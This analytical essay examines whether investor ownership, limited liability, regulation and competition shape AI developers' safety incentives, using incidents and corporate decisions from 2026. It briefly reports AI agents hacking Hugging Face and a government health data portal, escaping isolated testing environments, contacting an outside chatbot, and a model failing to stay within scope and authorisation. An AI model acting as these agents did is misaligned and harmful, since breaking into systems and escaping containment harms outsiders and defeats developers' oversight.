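Several accidents in 2026 affected people who had not bought anything from the developer responsible. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models. Australia's prime minister said OpenAI agents had also broken into a government health data portal. Anthropic found that its agents had escaped from what it thought was an isolated testing environment. Hindustan Times lists no such incident at xAI, which could mean that none occurred or that nobody reported one.

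Akey and Appel's study of factory pollution is the best guide here because it shows what happened when owners became less liable for harm to their neighbours. Its findings should apply to AI developers that expect to pay for only part of the damage they cause. But nobody yet knows how much courts would make developers pay for harm caused by their models, and that will affect how much they spend on prevention.

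Limited liability matters only if the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.42tn on 30 November, so its shareholders could pay for an accident as expensive as either of BP's. Its prospectus also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," which nobody could pay for. Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic accident.

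Suppose a precaution costs $1bn a year and cuts the annual chance of a $10tn catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. It prevents $5bn of expected harm a year. Owners with $1.4tn to lose save only $0.7bn a year in expected losses, so they decline it even if courts would make them pay everything they had.

An AI developer's shareholders would themselves suffer in a global catastrophe, whereas a factory's distant owners do not suffer when it pollutes a local river. This gives investors and founders a personal reason to be careful, but a much weaker one than full liability would, because each of them would bear only a tiny part of the total harm.

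The problem could be worse at xAI if SpaceX runs it as a separate subsidiary, because SpaceX might then lose only its investment in xAI, even after an accident that SpaceX as a whole could afford to pay for.

### Inspection and lost sales

The fall in malfunctions at American reactors after utilities sold them is a poor guide to AI developers, which face much weaker rules in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at each nuclear plant and can shut it down. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours.

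Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government centre that tests AI models, objects that AI companies are writing their own auditing standards. Boeing may be the closer comparison, since some of its own employees checked its aircraft on the regulator's behalf. However, an evaluator paid by another organisation would be more independent than those employees.

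Developers have some commercial reason to be careful, because a business won't want an agent that deletes its files or ignores its instructions, and it can switch to a rival more easily than a patient can leave a nursing home. But developers haven't obviously lost sales over accidents that harm outsiders. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the quarter when it disclosed that its agents had escaped. Growth had been faster in the previous quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mostly to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. The owner of a nuclear reactor has a much stronger incentive to prevent accidents, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

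### Speed and cost

Most large studies of ownership measure what happens when owners cut costs, for instance by employing fewer nursing assistants. AI developers seem to be under more pressure to move fast than to cut costs. Anthropic, for example, paid extra for $5bn of computing at short notice because its customers wanted more than it could supply.

A developer under pressure has more to gain from shortening its tests than from shrinking the team that runs them, as a rough calculation shows. If a new model would raise Anthropic's quarterly revenue of $17bn by 20%, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $1.6bn in sales, more than the company's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026. Dismissing 100 safety researchers who cost $1m a year each would save $100m a year.

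Computing capacity is a partial exception, because the company can't always buy more. About 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research during a sample week in July went to safety work. Moving all of that computing to other research would give the other research about 6% more, a fairly small gain. The share also doesn't show whether Anthropic devotes enough to safety, since nobody knows how much would be enough.

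This difference weakens the evidence that applies to AI. Researchers have measured the effects of cost-cutting at thousands of workplaces, but much of the evidence on pressure for speed comes from individual accidents, such as those involving Boeing, BP's Macondo well and Uber. These companies' work is more like AI development than running a nursing home is, but the accidents can't show how often pressure for speed leads to harm.

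### Decisions in 2026

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026. In August, Axios reported that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent escaped a secure testing environment and contacted an outside chatbot. It decided not to resume training the model involved.

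OpenAI also held back a separate model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation." Customers would have noticed that fault, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to delay as well as an ethical one. The training pauses are better evidence that it would accept a setback for safety, though they came after embarrassing accidents and complaints from a foreign government.

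Anthropic's decisions on slowing development were mixed. In February it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development across the industry, and ten days later the company released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. In the November amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

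On 30 November Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, saying it wanted to meet safety goals. This is the clearest sign so far that a listed AI developer will accept a delay. But the company had listed only eleven days earlier, and a delay of at least six weeks is short. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that, on the day before the listing, a group of scientists signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company."

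Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, thinks the developers' calls for caution seem meant to win over investors before the listings. If so, investors may encourage public announcements, such as a model delay, more than safety work they can't see.

### Why these decisions don't isolate investors' influence

Anthropic dropped its pledge while it was private and delayed a model eleven days after it listed. The accidents since July are a more likely reason for the change than the stock market, which had little time to make the company more careful. The accidents also affected OpenAI, which slowed down without listing. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore probably credit the listing with an effect of the accidents.

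Anthropic's founders also make the comparison harder, because they controlled much of what the company did before the listing and kept a majority of the votes afterwards. Their caution or haste could come from their own beliefs about AI, and investors may have bought shares because they shared those beliefs. Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, but that doesn't show what xAI did or whether SpaceX's shareholders influenced it.

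Share prices don't show a consistent view among investors either. The Nasdaq 100 index lost over $600bn in two days after Amodei's September essay, as traders feared that slower development would reduce spending on chips. When Anthropic announced its own delay, its shares rose by 15.9%. Rumours of strong sales could also explain the rise, as could buying by index funds, which had to purchase the shares because global indexes added them that day.

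The lock-ups offer a slightly better test because Anthropic fixed their dates in advance. If employees' wish to sell at a good price encourages haste, Anthropic would release models or shorten its testing of them unusually often just before the lock-ups expire. But this evidence would cover only one company over a few weeks, and Anthropic already plans to start training its next model in January, so the results could easily mislead.

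### Rivalry between developers

Competition alone, without pressure from investors, could explain the developers' haste. Anthropic made its new rule on pausing depend on its lead over competitors, and it warns in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors." Mowshowitz infers from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to speed up its own research.

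Suppose three more months of testing would prevent $7bn of expected harm to outsiders. The delay would cost the developer $5bn in expected profit if its rivals are far behind and $20bn if they are close. An owner who cares only about profit won't wait in either case, while one who also counts the harm to outsiders will wait only if rivals are far behind. The kind of owner therefore affects the decision only when rivals are far enough behind. If rivals would release equally dangerous models anyway, waiting prevents less harm, so an owner who counts that harm has less reason to wait.

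Studies in other industries found that ownership made a difference even among firms with the same competitors. Bernstein and Sheen compared restaurants in the same neighbourhood and found that those private equity controlled directly improved the most. But a restaurant can't expect to win the whole market by introducing a new menu first. AI developers may believe that whoever automates research first will stay ahead. If so, their owners' preferences would have less influence than owners' preferences had in those studies.

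Investors also affect how intensely developers compete. Their money lets developers sign very large computing contracts, and these fixed commitments make falling behind more expensive. A developer with few such commitments could afford to lose some customers while it ran more tests.

The gap between what Anthropic has promised and what it wants the law to require gives a rough idea of how much competition matters to it. Anthropic has reportedly promised to wait 14 days before it lets newly trained models help build their successors, while Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose*. Taken at face value, Anthropic would wait roughly seven to eleven weeks longer if its rivals had to do the same. But this may overstate the effect of competition, because a company risks little by asking for a strict law it doesn't expect Congress to pass.
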